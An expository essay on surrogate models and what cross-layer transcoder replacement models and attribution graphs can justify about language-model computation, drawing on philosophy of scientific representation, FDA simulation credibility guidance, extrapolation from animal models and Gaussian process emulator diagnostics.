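# Surrogate models and their lessons for replacement models of neural networks

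## What surrogates are, and how replacement models stand in for neural networks

A surrogate model is a simpler model that people study in place of a system, called the target, that is too slow or complex to study directly. Engineers and climate scientists have used surrogates for decades. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs, have begun to use them too. They replace parts of a language model with parts that are easier for a person to read, then follow the computation through the resulting model, which they call a replacement model.

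In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". They traced how this happened in a surrogate of the model. Units that respond to the word "Digital" drive units that promote an output starting with "DA", and these in turn raise the score of "DAG". Every step in this account is a step in the surrogate. Whether it can also be reported as a finding about the language model, and for which other inputs, depends on how the researchers built the surrogate and what they have checked since.

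### Emulators, reduced-order models and local surrogates

An emulator is a statistical surrogate for a slow computer simulation. If one run of a climate model takes days, the tens of thousands of runs needed to learn which input settings matter most, or which fit the observed weather, would take too long. So the analyst runs the simulator at perhaps a hundred well-spread settings and fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the results. For any new setting, the emulator predicts the output almost at once and gives a standard deviation for that prediction, which is small near the settings already run and larger in the gaps between them. The fit uses only the simulator's inputs and outputs, not its equations.

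A reduced-order model, by contrast, is built from the target's equations. A simulation of air flowing over a wing may track velocity and pressure at a million grid points, so its state is a vector $u$ with millions of entries. The states that occur in practice often lie close to a space of far fewer dimensions. The engineer runs the full simulation a few times, collects snapshots of $u$, and extracts from them a few typical patterns, say twenty, which become the orthonormal columns of a matrix $V$. The engineer then substitutes $u \approx Va$, where $a$ holds the twenty amplitudes, into the original equations. In the simplest case, the full system obeys $\dot{u} = Au$ and the reduced one obeys $\dot{a} = V^{\top}AV\,a$, which has twenty equations instead of millions. Such models are useful when answers are needed quickly or many times over, as in controlling a machine or searching through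 designs.

People build surrogates of machine-learning classifiers in order to read them, and rarely for speed, since the classifier is already fast enough. In the approach that Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) describe in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the analyst fits an interpretable model to the classifier's inputs and outputs, then interprets that model's components. A local surrogate does this around a single input. The best-known method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input (a sentence with some words deleted, for instance) and collects the classifier's output on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to these outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients serve as an explanation of that one prediction, so each new input needs a new fit.

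Replacement models share LIME's purpose, but while LIME copies a whole classifier from the outside, a replacement model copies certain internal parts one at a time and keeps the rest of the original network running. This makes it more like a reduced-order model. Understanding which parts it copies requires a rough picture of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

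### What gets replaced

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. It begins as an embedding of the token, and each layer adds to it twice, once from an attention module and once from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as

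$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}),$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The formula leaves out normalization, a rescaling of the stream that real models apply around these components. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, which are scores for every possible next token.

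Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a pattern of weights that sets how much each position draws from each earlier one, then uses those weights to sum linearly transformed copies of the information at the earlier positions. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but given the pattern, everything else a head does is linear. The whole construction below depends on this linearity.

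The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a person tracing a computation from neuron to neuron soon reaches neurons they can't sensibly label.

Hence the transcoder: a wide, sparsely active network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the notation of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses transcoders to look for planning in the Qwen-3 language models,

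$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = W_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the MLP's input, $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}'$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output, and $f$ is a function that sets most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ to zero. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a feature. Each Qwen-3 transcoder has 163,840 features, and any one token activates only a few of them. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens that its column of $W_{dec}$ promotes.

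Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature takes its input at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one. Let $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ the output of the original MLP there. The feature activations are

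$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}),$$

where JumpReLU returns zero for any number below a threshold and leaves larger numbers as they are. The reconstructed MLP output adds up what features at this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimizes the sum of two losses while the language model itself stays fixed. The first is the reconstruction error over the $L$ layers,

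$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2,$$

and the second is a penalty on having many features active at once,

$$L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert \mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

with $N$ features per layer, all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ strung together in $\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}$, and two constants, $\lambda$ and $c$, that the researchers choose. Since $\tanh$ levels off at one, a strongly active feature costs about the same as a very strongly active one, and the penalty comes close to counting active features. Multiplying by the size of the decoder vectors closes a loophole: otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoders to match.

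The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, has 30 million, with an average of 235 active. CLTs need many parameters because every pair of an earlier and a later layer has its own decoder matrix. Barez and colleagues calculate that the number of parameters therefore grows with the square of the network's depth.

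Neither of the two losses contains a term for the network's final prediction or for how an MLP computes its output from its input. A CLT that computed the right $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ in a different way from the MLP would score just as well.

### The replacement model

The replacement model uses a trained CLT in place of the original network's MLPs. The rest of the network, including attention, runs as usual. At each layer, the model computes the CLT features from the current residual stream and adds $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ to the stream where the MLP's output would have gone. It can run on any prompt.

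However, the CLT was trained only on residual streams from the original network. In the replacement model, the first layer's reconstruction is slightly off, so the second layer's features receive a stream that the original network would not have produced. Their reconstruction is off by somewhat more, and the errors keep accumulating with depth. Even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original network's on only about half of a set of test prompts.

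Attention layers can be replaced too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces them with thousands of sparsely active heads that each write along a single direction. MLPs can also be replaced with something other than transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and corrected their combined output with a trained linear map. From here on, "replacement model" means the original network with transcoders in place of its MLPs, unless otherwise noted.

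### The local replacement model

A surrogate that gets the next token wrong half the time is poorly suited to tracing how the network got it right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a second model for tracing, the local replacement model, which they build anew for each prompt in four steps.

1. Run the original network on the prompt, and record every MLP output, every attention pattern and every normalization denominator (the number by which a normalization step divides the stream).
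2. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values, as constants.
4. At every layer and token position, add a further constant equal to what the transcoder missed there, $\mathbf{e}^{\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$.

On its own prompt, this model by construction matches the original network exactly in every layer's residual stream and in the logits. Both models start from the same token embeddings. The first attention layer has the same input and attention pattern in both, so it writes the same output. The transcoder then receives the same input as the original MLP and produces $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{1}$, and adding $\mathbf{e}^{1}$ gives $\mathbf{y}^{1}$. Both models therefore enter the second layer with identical residual streams, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

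The match would be just as exact if the transcoders' weights were random, because the constants would make up the whole difference. So the match is no evidence that the features have captured anything about the network. It also holds only for the prompt used to compute the constants. For example, if at one place, along one direction, the MLP's output is 2.0 and the transcoder's is 1.7, the stored constant is 0.3. If changing a word in the prompt then raises the MLP's output to 2.6 and the transcoder's to 1.9, the local replacement model still adds 0.3 and gets 2.2, which is 0.4 too low. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from it.

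The construction leaves only one kind of nonlinearity, the threshold at which each feature switches on, because attention with a fixed pattern and division by a constant are both linear. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method beyond language models, to a diffusion model, which generates images over many timesteps. There, the exact match holds for one prompt at one timestep, up to rounding error.

### Attribution graphs and error nodes

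An attribution graph is a map of the linear effects inside a local replacement model. Its nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the leading candidates for the next token, and the error constants from step 4. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source. To get $w_{s \to t}$, one takes the vectors that $s$ writes into the stream, carries them along every linear path to $t$ (straight up the residual stream, or across positions through the frozen attention heads), and measures how far they line up with the direction to which $t$ responds. Because everything on the way is linear, the incoming edges of a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. A researcher can therefore say that so much of a feature's activity came from this source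 and so much from that one, with nothing left over.

The graph for the acronym prompt has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the first letter of the word and then towards "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the attention heads attend. An attribution graph cannot show this effect because step 3 turned the attention patterns into constants, so the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why it moved.

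Even a short prompt can produce a full graph with millions of edges, which is far too many to inspect, so software prunes it. By default, the software keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, which people then sort into groups by hand. The three paths above come from a diagram produced this way.

Each error node holds what the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one place on one prompt. It has edges going out, because the missing piece affected later features, but none coming in, because it is a recorded constant with no causes inside the model, so tracing stops there. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which proposes a different way of training CLTs, therefore measures how much of a computation the graph explains by the share of influence that runs through features rather than error nodes. On some prompts that share is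 very small. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but they could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The local replacement model still matched the network perfectly on that prompt.

### Three kinds of claim

The sentence "the network completes the acronym the way the graph shows" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

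A claim based on a replacement model may be about what the network outputs. The replacement model can support such a claim to the extent that its outputs match the network's, which is called agreement. The outputs to match could be the network's predictions or those of its MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons, once corrected, matched the predictions more closely than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. A local replacement model matches the network exactly on its own prompt by construction, so this agreement is not evidence in its favour.

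Most people who publish an attribution graph are making a stronger claim, about the steps by which the network reaches its output. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the surrogate reaches its outputs by the same steps as the target. A surrogate can match the target's outputs without being mechanistically faithful. For example, a printed multiplication table and a pocket calculator give the same product for every pair of numbers in the table, but only the calculator computes it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that, in their own method, a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might still have learned a different function, whose outputs would differ from the network's on unfamiliar inputs.

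Other claims are about how the network would respond to a change, either to its input or inside the network. A question about an input change might be what the model would write if the group were called "Numerical" instead of "Digital". An emulator is built to answer such questions about its simulator, and it can answer them well without sharing any of the simulator's steps. The multiplication table and the calculator differ in how they respond to internal changes, since smudging one cell of the table loses one product, while damaging one circuit in the calculator makes many products wrong. A claim about steps therefore implies predictions about internal changes, and researchers use those predictions to test it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, build this idea into a scale of claims about features. Near the bottom is the claim that a feature is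 present in the network's activations. Near the top is the claim that the feature helps explain what the network computes, which requires intervening on the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues ran such a test on the acronym. In the original network, they reversed the sign of the "Digital" features' contribution, and the features that promote "DA" became less active, as expected from the graph. Throughout the experiment, they held the attention patterns at their values from the undisturbed run. This is a fair test of the graph, which is based on the same assumption, but it doesn't show what the network would do if its attention could shift in response.

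## Saying what is to be inferred, and what would justify it

The acronym experiment supports the narrow claim that, in the 18-layer model, on that prompt and with attention held fixed, reversing the "Digital" features makes the "DA" features less active. The attribution graph suggested this claim along with thousands of others that nobody has tested. Philosophers of science use the term "surrogative reasoning", which goes back to a 1991 paper by Chris Swoyer, for the step from a fact about a stand-in to a claim about its target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*, an acceptable theory of representation has to explain such reasoning, for example how a doctor can learn about a patient's bones from an X-ray picture. The theories disagree about what justifies the doctor's inference.

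### Three accounts of a model ship

*Scientific Representation*, a short book by Nguyen and Frigg (2022), describes a shipbuilder who must choose a new engine for the ocean liner SS *Monterey*. The shipbuilder makes a model at a scale of 1:100, drags it through a tank and measures the water's resistance. Multiplying the result by 100 gives the wrong answer for the full-size ship. The correct calculation takes several steps, which the British engineer William Froude worked out in the nineteenth century.

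Froude split the complete resistance $R_C$ into friction with the water, $R_F$, and the resistance that comes from making waves, $R_W$:

$$R_C = R_F + R_W.$$

By towing planks of various lengths and finishes, he arrived at a formula for friction, $R_F = f S V^{1.825}$, where $S$ is the wetted area, $V$ is the speed, and $f$ depends on the length and roughness of the surface. The shipbuilder uses the formula to calculate the model's friction and subtracts it from the measured total, which leaves the model's wave-making resistance. The next step is to find the speeds at which model and ship make the same pattern of waves. With $M$ for the model, $T$ for the target and $L$ for length, these speeds satisfy

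$$\frac{V^M}{V^T} = \sqrt{\frac{L^M}{L^T}},$$

so a 1:100 model has to move at 2 knots to stand in for a ship moving at 20. At matching speeds,

$$R_W^T = \frac{\Delta^T}{\Delta^M}\, R_W^M,$$

where $\Delta$ is displacement, the quantity of water that the hull pushes aside. Displacement grows with the cube of length, so here the ratio is a million.

Suppose the model meets a total resistance of 1.4 newtons, of which friction accounts for 1.1. The remaining 0.3 newtons scale up to 300,000 newtons for the ship, and the shipbuilder then adds the ship's own friction, calculated from the formula. Multiplying the original reading by 100 would have given only 140 newtons, which is far too low.

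Swoyer would justify the inference by the structure the model and the ship share. Parts of one correspond to parts of the other and are related in the same way, so a conclusion about the first carries over to the second. This explains well why a shipbuilder can use two models to tell which of two hulls makes smaller waves. Nguyen and Frigg object that accounts based on resemblance or matching structure fit many successful models badly. Physicists use a model with infinitely many sites to study how a metal becomes magnetic, but a metal bar has finitely many atoms, so the two can't match one to one. A defender of shared structure might reply that Froude's equations are themselves the mapping between model and ship. But then, as Nguyen and Frigg point out about resemblance, the label is applied only after the equations have justified the inference. Someone who knew only that the two hulls had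 the same structure would not know whether to multiply by a hundred or a million.

Suárez (2004), in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, gives up the search for one relation that all models bear to their targets. He sets two conditions that a scientific representation must meet, without claiming that they are sufficient. People's established use of the object must direct a competent and informed person to the target, and the object must allow that person to draw specific inferences about the target, of a kind that an arbitrary sign would not allow. His example is two pens on a sheet of paper. If the pens stand for ships and the paper for the sea, one can infer that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide. One can infer much less if the paper stands for the ships and the pens for the sea. On this account, the shipbuilder is entitled to the inference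 because they know how naval engineers reason from towing tanks and reason that way correctly.

Correct reasoning can still end in a false conclusion. Suárez imagines a photograph of himself waving a Union Jack at a parade for the Queen. A competent viewer might well infer from it that he is British, which he is not. Contessa similarly says in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* that inferences from a model can be valid without being sound.

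This distinction is useful for attribution graphs because the two kinds of mistake have different remedies. A person who concludes from the acronym graph that "National" plays no part in the answer has misread the graph, which leaves out effects on attention. Knowing the notation better would prevent this mistake. A person who reads the graph correctly may still be wrong about the network, because the transcoder may have learned different steps, and only experiments on the network can reveal that. Suárez's account is less helpful on what competence is. Naval engineers have had more than a century to work that out for towing tanks, whereas attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders date from 2025.

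Nguyen and Frigg call their own account DEKI, after its four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. The model ship denotes the *Monterey*. It exemplifies its wave-making resistance, meaning that it has this feature and that the experiment singles the feature out, unlike the model's colour, and makes it measurable. A key, here the displacement equation, then converts this feature into one that the target might have. Finally, the shipbuilder imputes the converted feature to the *Monterey* by asserting that the ship will meet 300,000 newtons of wave-making resistance. The model represents the ship even if this assertion is false, and even an empty barrel can represent the ship, though badly.

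A key need not involve any likeness. On the London Underground map, for example, red stands for the Central line by convention. An inference from a model is therefore justified by whatever supports the key, which for Froude was a mixture of theory and observation. Nguyen and Frigg say that philosophers cannot supply keys in advance, and they describe the key as a blank that the model's users must fill in. The main thing is that users know the blank is there and don't assume that reality is just like the model.

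Philosophers still disagree about parts of this. *Denotation Inference and Scientific Representation* defends an inferential account that does not appeal to similarity, shared structure or denotation, and Sartori, in *Smugglers of reference*, examines whether it can do without denotation. This dispute matters little for replacement models, since everyone knows which network a given replacement model stands for, but the key is less obvious.

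### A key for attribution graphs

The definitions and tests that Ameisen and colleagues give are enough to write one out. The right-hand column states what each claim rests on.

| In the graph | Claim about the network on this prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is active at a token | The residual stream there has a large enough component along the feature's input direction | Arithmetic: the local replacement model and the network have the same stream |
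| The feature has the label "Digital" | That component carries information about the word "digital" | The texts that a person or a program looked at when choosing the label |
| The feature writes a vector into the stream | The network's MLPs wrote that vector because the input direction was present | Experiments on the network |
| An edge links one feature to another | If the MLPs did write the first feature's vector, this much of it reached the second feature's input | Arithmetic, with attention patterns and normalization frozen |
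| Several features form one group | These features play the same role here | The researcher's judgement, and experiments on the whole group |
| An error node has a strong effect | The MLP wrote something important here that the features miss | Arithmetic; the cause and the meaning remain unknown |
| A feature or an edge is absent | None | Pruning, frozen attention and inactive features can all hide a real influence |

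Several of these claims, including those about edges, follow from arithmetic alone. An edge's weight is calculated from the network's own attention heads and residual stream, and only the two vectors at its ends come from the transcoder. The riskier claims are about the nodes. A transcoder feature replaces part of an MLP, and anyone who treats it as a step in the network is claiming that the MLP, given this input, produces this output for this reason, so a path through five features depends on five such claims.

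With a cross-layer transcoder, the third row needs more care, because one feature writes to many layers, which nothing in the original network does. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an analogy to be completed with a country. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, the graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. With the cross-layer transcoder, those features all collapsed into features at layer 1. The second graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. If that process also occurs in the network, the cross-layer graph misdescribes the network. The key should therefore translate a cross-layer feature as "the MLPs at these layers together wrote this", and readers should not infer the number of steps in the network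 from the number in the graph.

What a graph leaves out is the easiest part to misread. Claude 3.5 Haiku received the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it should continue with "Sally". The graph has edges running from the earlier "Sally" straight to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Work on smaller models suggests that attention finds it because "Aunt" came before it. A graph that contains only active features also leaves out inactive features, which can matter. For example, when Haiku recognizes a famous name, it suppresses features that would otherwise lead it to say that it can't answer.

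A label for a group of features may not hold on other prompts. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the group for his name includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Including it is reasonable because it plays the same role as the others on this prompt, but the group's label would be wrong on a prompt about business jargon. Pruning also changes which claims a graph can support, so a claim that a path is the main one needs the graph's completeness score alongside it. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness by how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one pruned to 55 nodes at the default setting scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

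Froude filled in his key by towing planks. Ameisen and colleagues did something similar for the third row by switching off one feature at a time in the network and measuring how much later features changed. They compared the sizes of these changes with the influence the graphs predicted, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is high enough to help decide which connections to test first, but too low to justify asserting an untested one. A ranking also doesn't show how large an effect will be.

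A very accurate transcoder would make these tests unnecessary if it allowed a type of reasoning that Nguyen and Frigg call a limit key. For example, a stunt planner who wants to know how fast a car must go to jump across a half-open drawbridge may calculate the path of a sphere in a vacuum. The model has no air resistance, but the real path gets closer to the calculated one as air resistance falls, so the planner may use the calculated path if air resistance is low. This reasoning depends on the mathematical condition that, as resistance falls towards zero, the path approaches the one the model has at exactly zero. The condition fails for a function that equals 1 everywhere except at zero, where it equals 2, because the function stays at 1 however close one gets to zero.

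So far there is little evidence for the analogous claim that a transcoder's steps approach the network's as its reconstruction error shrinks. When Ameisen and colleagues made their cross-layer transcoders larger, the reconstructions improved. But when they disturbed the network and the local replacement model in the same way, the effects matched no better with the larger transcoders, and there were signs that they matched slightly worse. A small reconstruction error therefore can't take the place of an experiment in supporting claims about steps.

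### Adequacy for a purpose

Even with a good key, some claims need more support than others. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that we should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, since almost every model is false in some respects. Adequacy depends on how well the model fits its target, but also on who will use it, by what method and in what circumstances. The Underground map is adequate for planning a train journey but not for deciding whether to walk between two stations, and a single accuracy score would not show this difference.

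After doubts arose about some of the climate models in CMIP6, an international collection, scientists gave those models less weight or left them out when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* treats this as a case of judging adequacy for a purpose.

Parker's inclusion of the user matters a great deal for replacement models, because the most accurate possible model of a network is a copy of the network, which is useless to someone who can't read it. A larger transcoder may also suit one purpose better and another worse. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features seemed to become more specialized as the transcoder grew. The largest transcoder is probably the best choice for explaining one prompt as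 completely as possible. A smaller one might be better for finding out what such prompts have in common, even though it reconstructs the network less accurately.

Researchers could use a standard of adequacy to excuse a model's failings if they chose the purpose after seeing what the model could do. Engineers deal with this by requiring the purpose in writing first. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a way to judge simulations that manufacturers use to support applications to sell devices. The guidance draws on V&V 40, a verification and validation standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, reported that an earlier draft of the guidance laid out the assessment in nine steps.

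In the standard, the manufacturer first states the question of interest, which is the decision or concern that needs an answer. It then states the context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. These determine the model risk, the possibility that relying on the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and on how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The greater the risk, the more evidence the manufacturer has to provide that the model is credible for that use.

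Suppose a company has designed a pump that keeps blood moving during heart surgery. The question of interest is whether the pump would break up too many red blood cells at the flow rates surgeons use. A simulation calculates the stresses on the cells, and a formula converts these stresses into a rate of damage. In one context of use, the company runs the simulation to find the flow rate at which damage should be greatest, then pumps real blood at several rates in the laboratory, including that one. An error in the simulation might lead to a badly chosen test, but the company would still have measurements of real damage. In another context of use, the company submits the simulation's result and skips the laboratory test, so the simulation has far more influence. If the company also wants to sell the pump for supporting patients with failing hearts for weeks at a time, an error would also have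 worse consequences, because damage has longer to accumulate.

For the low-risk use, comparing the simulated flow with measurements from a few settings might be enough. For the high-risk use, the simulation's equations are the same, but a reviewer could reasonably ask for measurements of blood damage in this pump over its whole range of speeds and flow rates, each with an estimated uncertainty.

An attribution graph can also have different contexts of use. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use their graphs to generate hypotheses, which they then test by disturbing the network. If a graph is misleading, they waste some experiments. If a company cited the same graph as evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests for a reason that will hold up after release, much more would depend on the graph, and an error could do real harm. When a researcher writes "the graph shows how the model refuses"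 without stating the intended use, readers can't judge whether the supporting tests were enough.

The analogy with devices is limited because the FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that it does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. The laws of fluid flow give an engineer some reason to trust a simulation at settings nobody has measured. A transcoder's weights come from training, with no comparable theory behind them. If anything, a transcoder should need more direct testing than a physics-based model at the same level of risk.

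### The extrapolator's circle

Much of this evidence involves comparing a surrogate with its target, but for some targets that seems to require knowing what the surrogate was meant to reveal. Toxicologists, for example, test a chemical on rats because they cannot test it on people. To know that rats are a good guide, they need to know that rats and people respond alike in the relevant ways. But if they already knew how people respond, they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

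Some differences between rats and people don't undermine the inference. Reiss (2017) explains that a difference is important if it concerns a feature responsible for the causal relation. For a claim about toxicity, the digestive system matters, but the length of the tail presumably doesn't. *Models and mechanisms* sets two challenges for any account of extrapolation from animals. It must explain how the inference can be justified despite some causally relevant differences, and how researchers can establish that an animal is suitable with only limited knowledge of people.

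Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out, step by step, how the cause produces its effect in the animal, then compare animal and human at the steps where a significant difference is most likely. If an early difference would have to show up at a later step, checking the later step may be enough. This avoids the circle when the intermediate steps in people are easier to study than the final outcome.

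His example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on grain and nuts and causes liver cancer. Adult mice resist it much better than rats do, so it matters which species people resemble more. In all three species, liver enzymes convert aflatoxin into a reactive compound that can bind to DNA and cause mutations. Other enzymes can neutralize the compound first, and they do this very efficiently in mice but much less well in rats and people. Researchers can learn this without giving anyone aflatoxin, by studying the enzymes in samples of liver tissue and looking for damaged DNA in people who have eaten contaminated food. The comparison suggests that rats are the better model for people. However, aflatoxin has caused cancer in infant mice. This finding fits Steel's method better than it fits a simple rule about species, because the method depends on whether the steps match, and the steps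 can differ between young and adult animals.

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares this method with three others, and one of its cases is the development of cholesterol-lowering statins. It concludes that extrapolation is more reliable the more directly a method establishes that the animal and people share a mechanism. Trott suggests in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many problems in language model research are also problems of extrapolation.

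Comparative process tracing suggests checking a replacement model first where it is most likely to differ from the network. Likely places include features that replace an MLP's nonlinear computation, steps where the attention patterns might change, and parts of the graph with large error nodes. The shortcut of checking only a late step is riskier here because information can reach a late feature by many routes. That feature might respond as predicted even though an early step in the graph has no counterpart in the network.

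### When the target is easy to run

Replacement models serve a very different purpose from almost all the other surrogates described so far. Engineers use a surrogate because the target is slow, expensive or dangerous to experiment on. A researcher with access to a neural network's weights can run it at will and record or change any number inside it. The researcher replaces parts of the network only to make it readable.

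Agreement with the original therefore matters for a different reason in replacement models than in emulators. An emulator of a climate simulation is useful if it predicts the simulation's output well. A replacement model isn't needed to predict what a language model will write, since running the language model is quicker and always right. Its agreement with the language model matters only as evidence for claims about the steps that produce the output. A replacement model with excellent agreement would be of no use if it were no more readable than the original.

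Much of the checking is easier when the target is easy to access. An interpretability researcher can test any row of the key on the network itself, on thousands of prompts if necessary, whereas the shipbuilder must reason from the tank because the refitted *Monterey* has not yet sailed. The researcher can also run the network on the same prompt with and without a feature's contribution, keeping everything else the same. This makes the tests cleaner than in toxicology, where a researcher who gives a rat aflatoxin can't find out what the same rat would have done without it. The extrapolator's circle therefore hardly arises for questions about outputs or about the effects of a specified change.

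The problem returns in another form for questions about steps. Toxicologists know enough chemistry to recognize an enzyme in a human liver without first studying a rat. Researchers have no such independent description of the steps in a language model. If they had one, they wouldn't need the transcoder. They can measure an MLP's output exactly, but they rely on a feature from the transcoder to say that part of it means "an acronym starting with DA". The researchers ran the acronym experiment in the original network, but they used the replacement model's list of features to choose what to reverse and what to watch for afterwards. The result is good evidence that the directions they tested affect each other as the graph predicts. However, a different transcoder might divide the same MLP outputs into different features, and some of those might pass the same kind of test. In that case, neither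 the experiment nor more runs of the network would settle which division, if either, matches the steps that the network takes.

The network runs fast, so a researcher can quickly check the acronym graph against it on the prompt the graph was built from. But a claim about how the model completes acronyms in general also covers prompts that nobody has written yet. Attribution graphs take a person considerable time to read, so researchers will read only a tiny fraction of the graphs they could compute. They need a way to tell in advance which other prompts a finding covers, and an easy way to notice when it no longer holds.

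## Measuring agreement on cases the surrogate was not fitted to

The simplest way to test whether a surrogate works on new cases is to run it on some and compare its outputs with the target's. Statisticians have developed careful rules for testing emulators this way. Each new case requires another run of a slow simulator, so they try to learn as much as possible from a small number.

### How an emulator makes its predictions

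A Gaussian process emulator depends on two assumptions about the simulator. One is that the output roughly follows a simple trend, such as a straight line in each input. The other is that departures from this trend are similar at inputs that lie close together. Bastos and O’Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, express the second assumption as a correlation between the departures at two inputs $x$ and $x'$:

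$$C(x,x') = \exp\left\{-\sum_{k}\left(\frac{x_k-x'_k}{\psi_k}\right)^2\right\}.$$

The correlation is 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Each input variable $k$ has its own correlation length $\psi_k$, which is long if the output changes smoothly with that variable and short if it changes abruptly.

Suppose the analyst has run the simulator at $n$ training inputs and collected the outputs in a vector $\mathbf{y}$. Let $h(x)^{\top}\beta$ be the trend at $x$, and let $H\beta$ list the trend's values at the training inputs. The matrix $A$ holds the correlations among the training inputs, and the vector $t(x)$ holds the correlations between a new input $x$ and each of them. If the departures have variance $\sigma^2$, the emulator's predictive mean and variance at $x$ are

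$$m(x) = h(x)^{\top}\beta + t(x)^{\top}A^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-H\beta), \qquad v(x) = \sigma^2\left[1 - t(x)^{\top}A^{-1}t(x)\right].$$

The mean is the trend plus a correction. The vector $\mathbf{y}-H\beta$ holds the training runs' departures from the trend. Multiplying it by $t(x)^{\top}A^{-1}$ gives a weighted sum in which runs near $x$ count most and runs close to each other aren't counted twice. The variance starts at $\sigma^2$ and shrinks according to how informative the training runs are about the output at $x$. In practice the analyst also has to estimate $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$, which adds some uncertainty.

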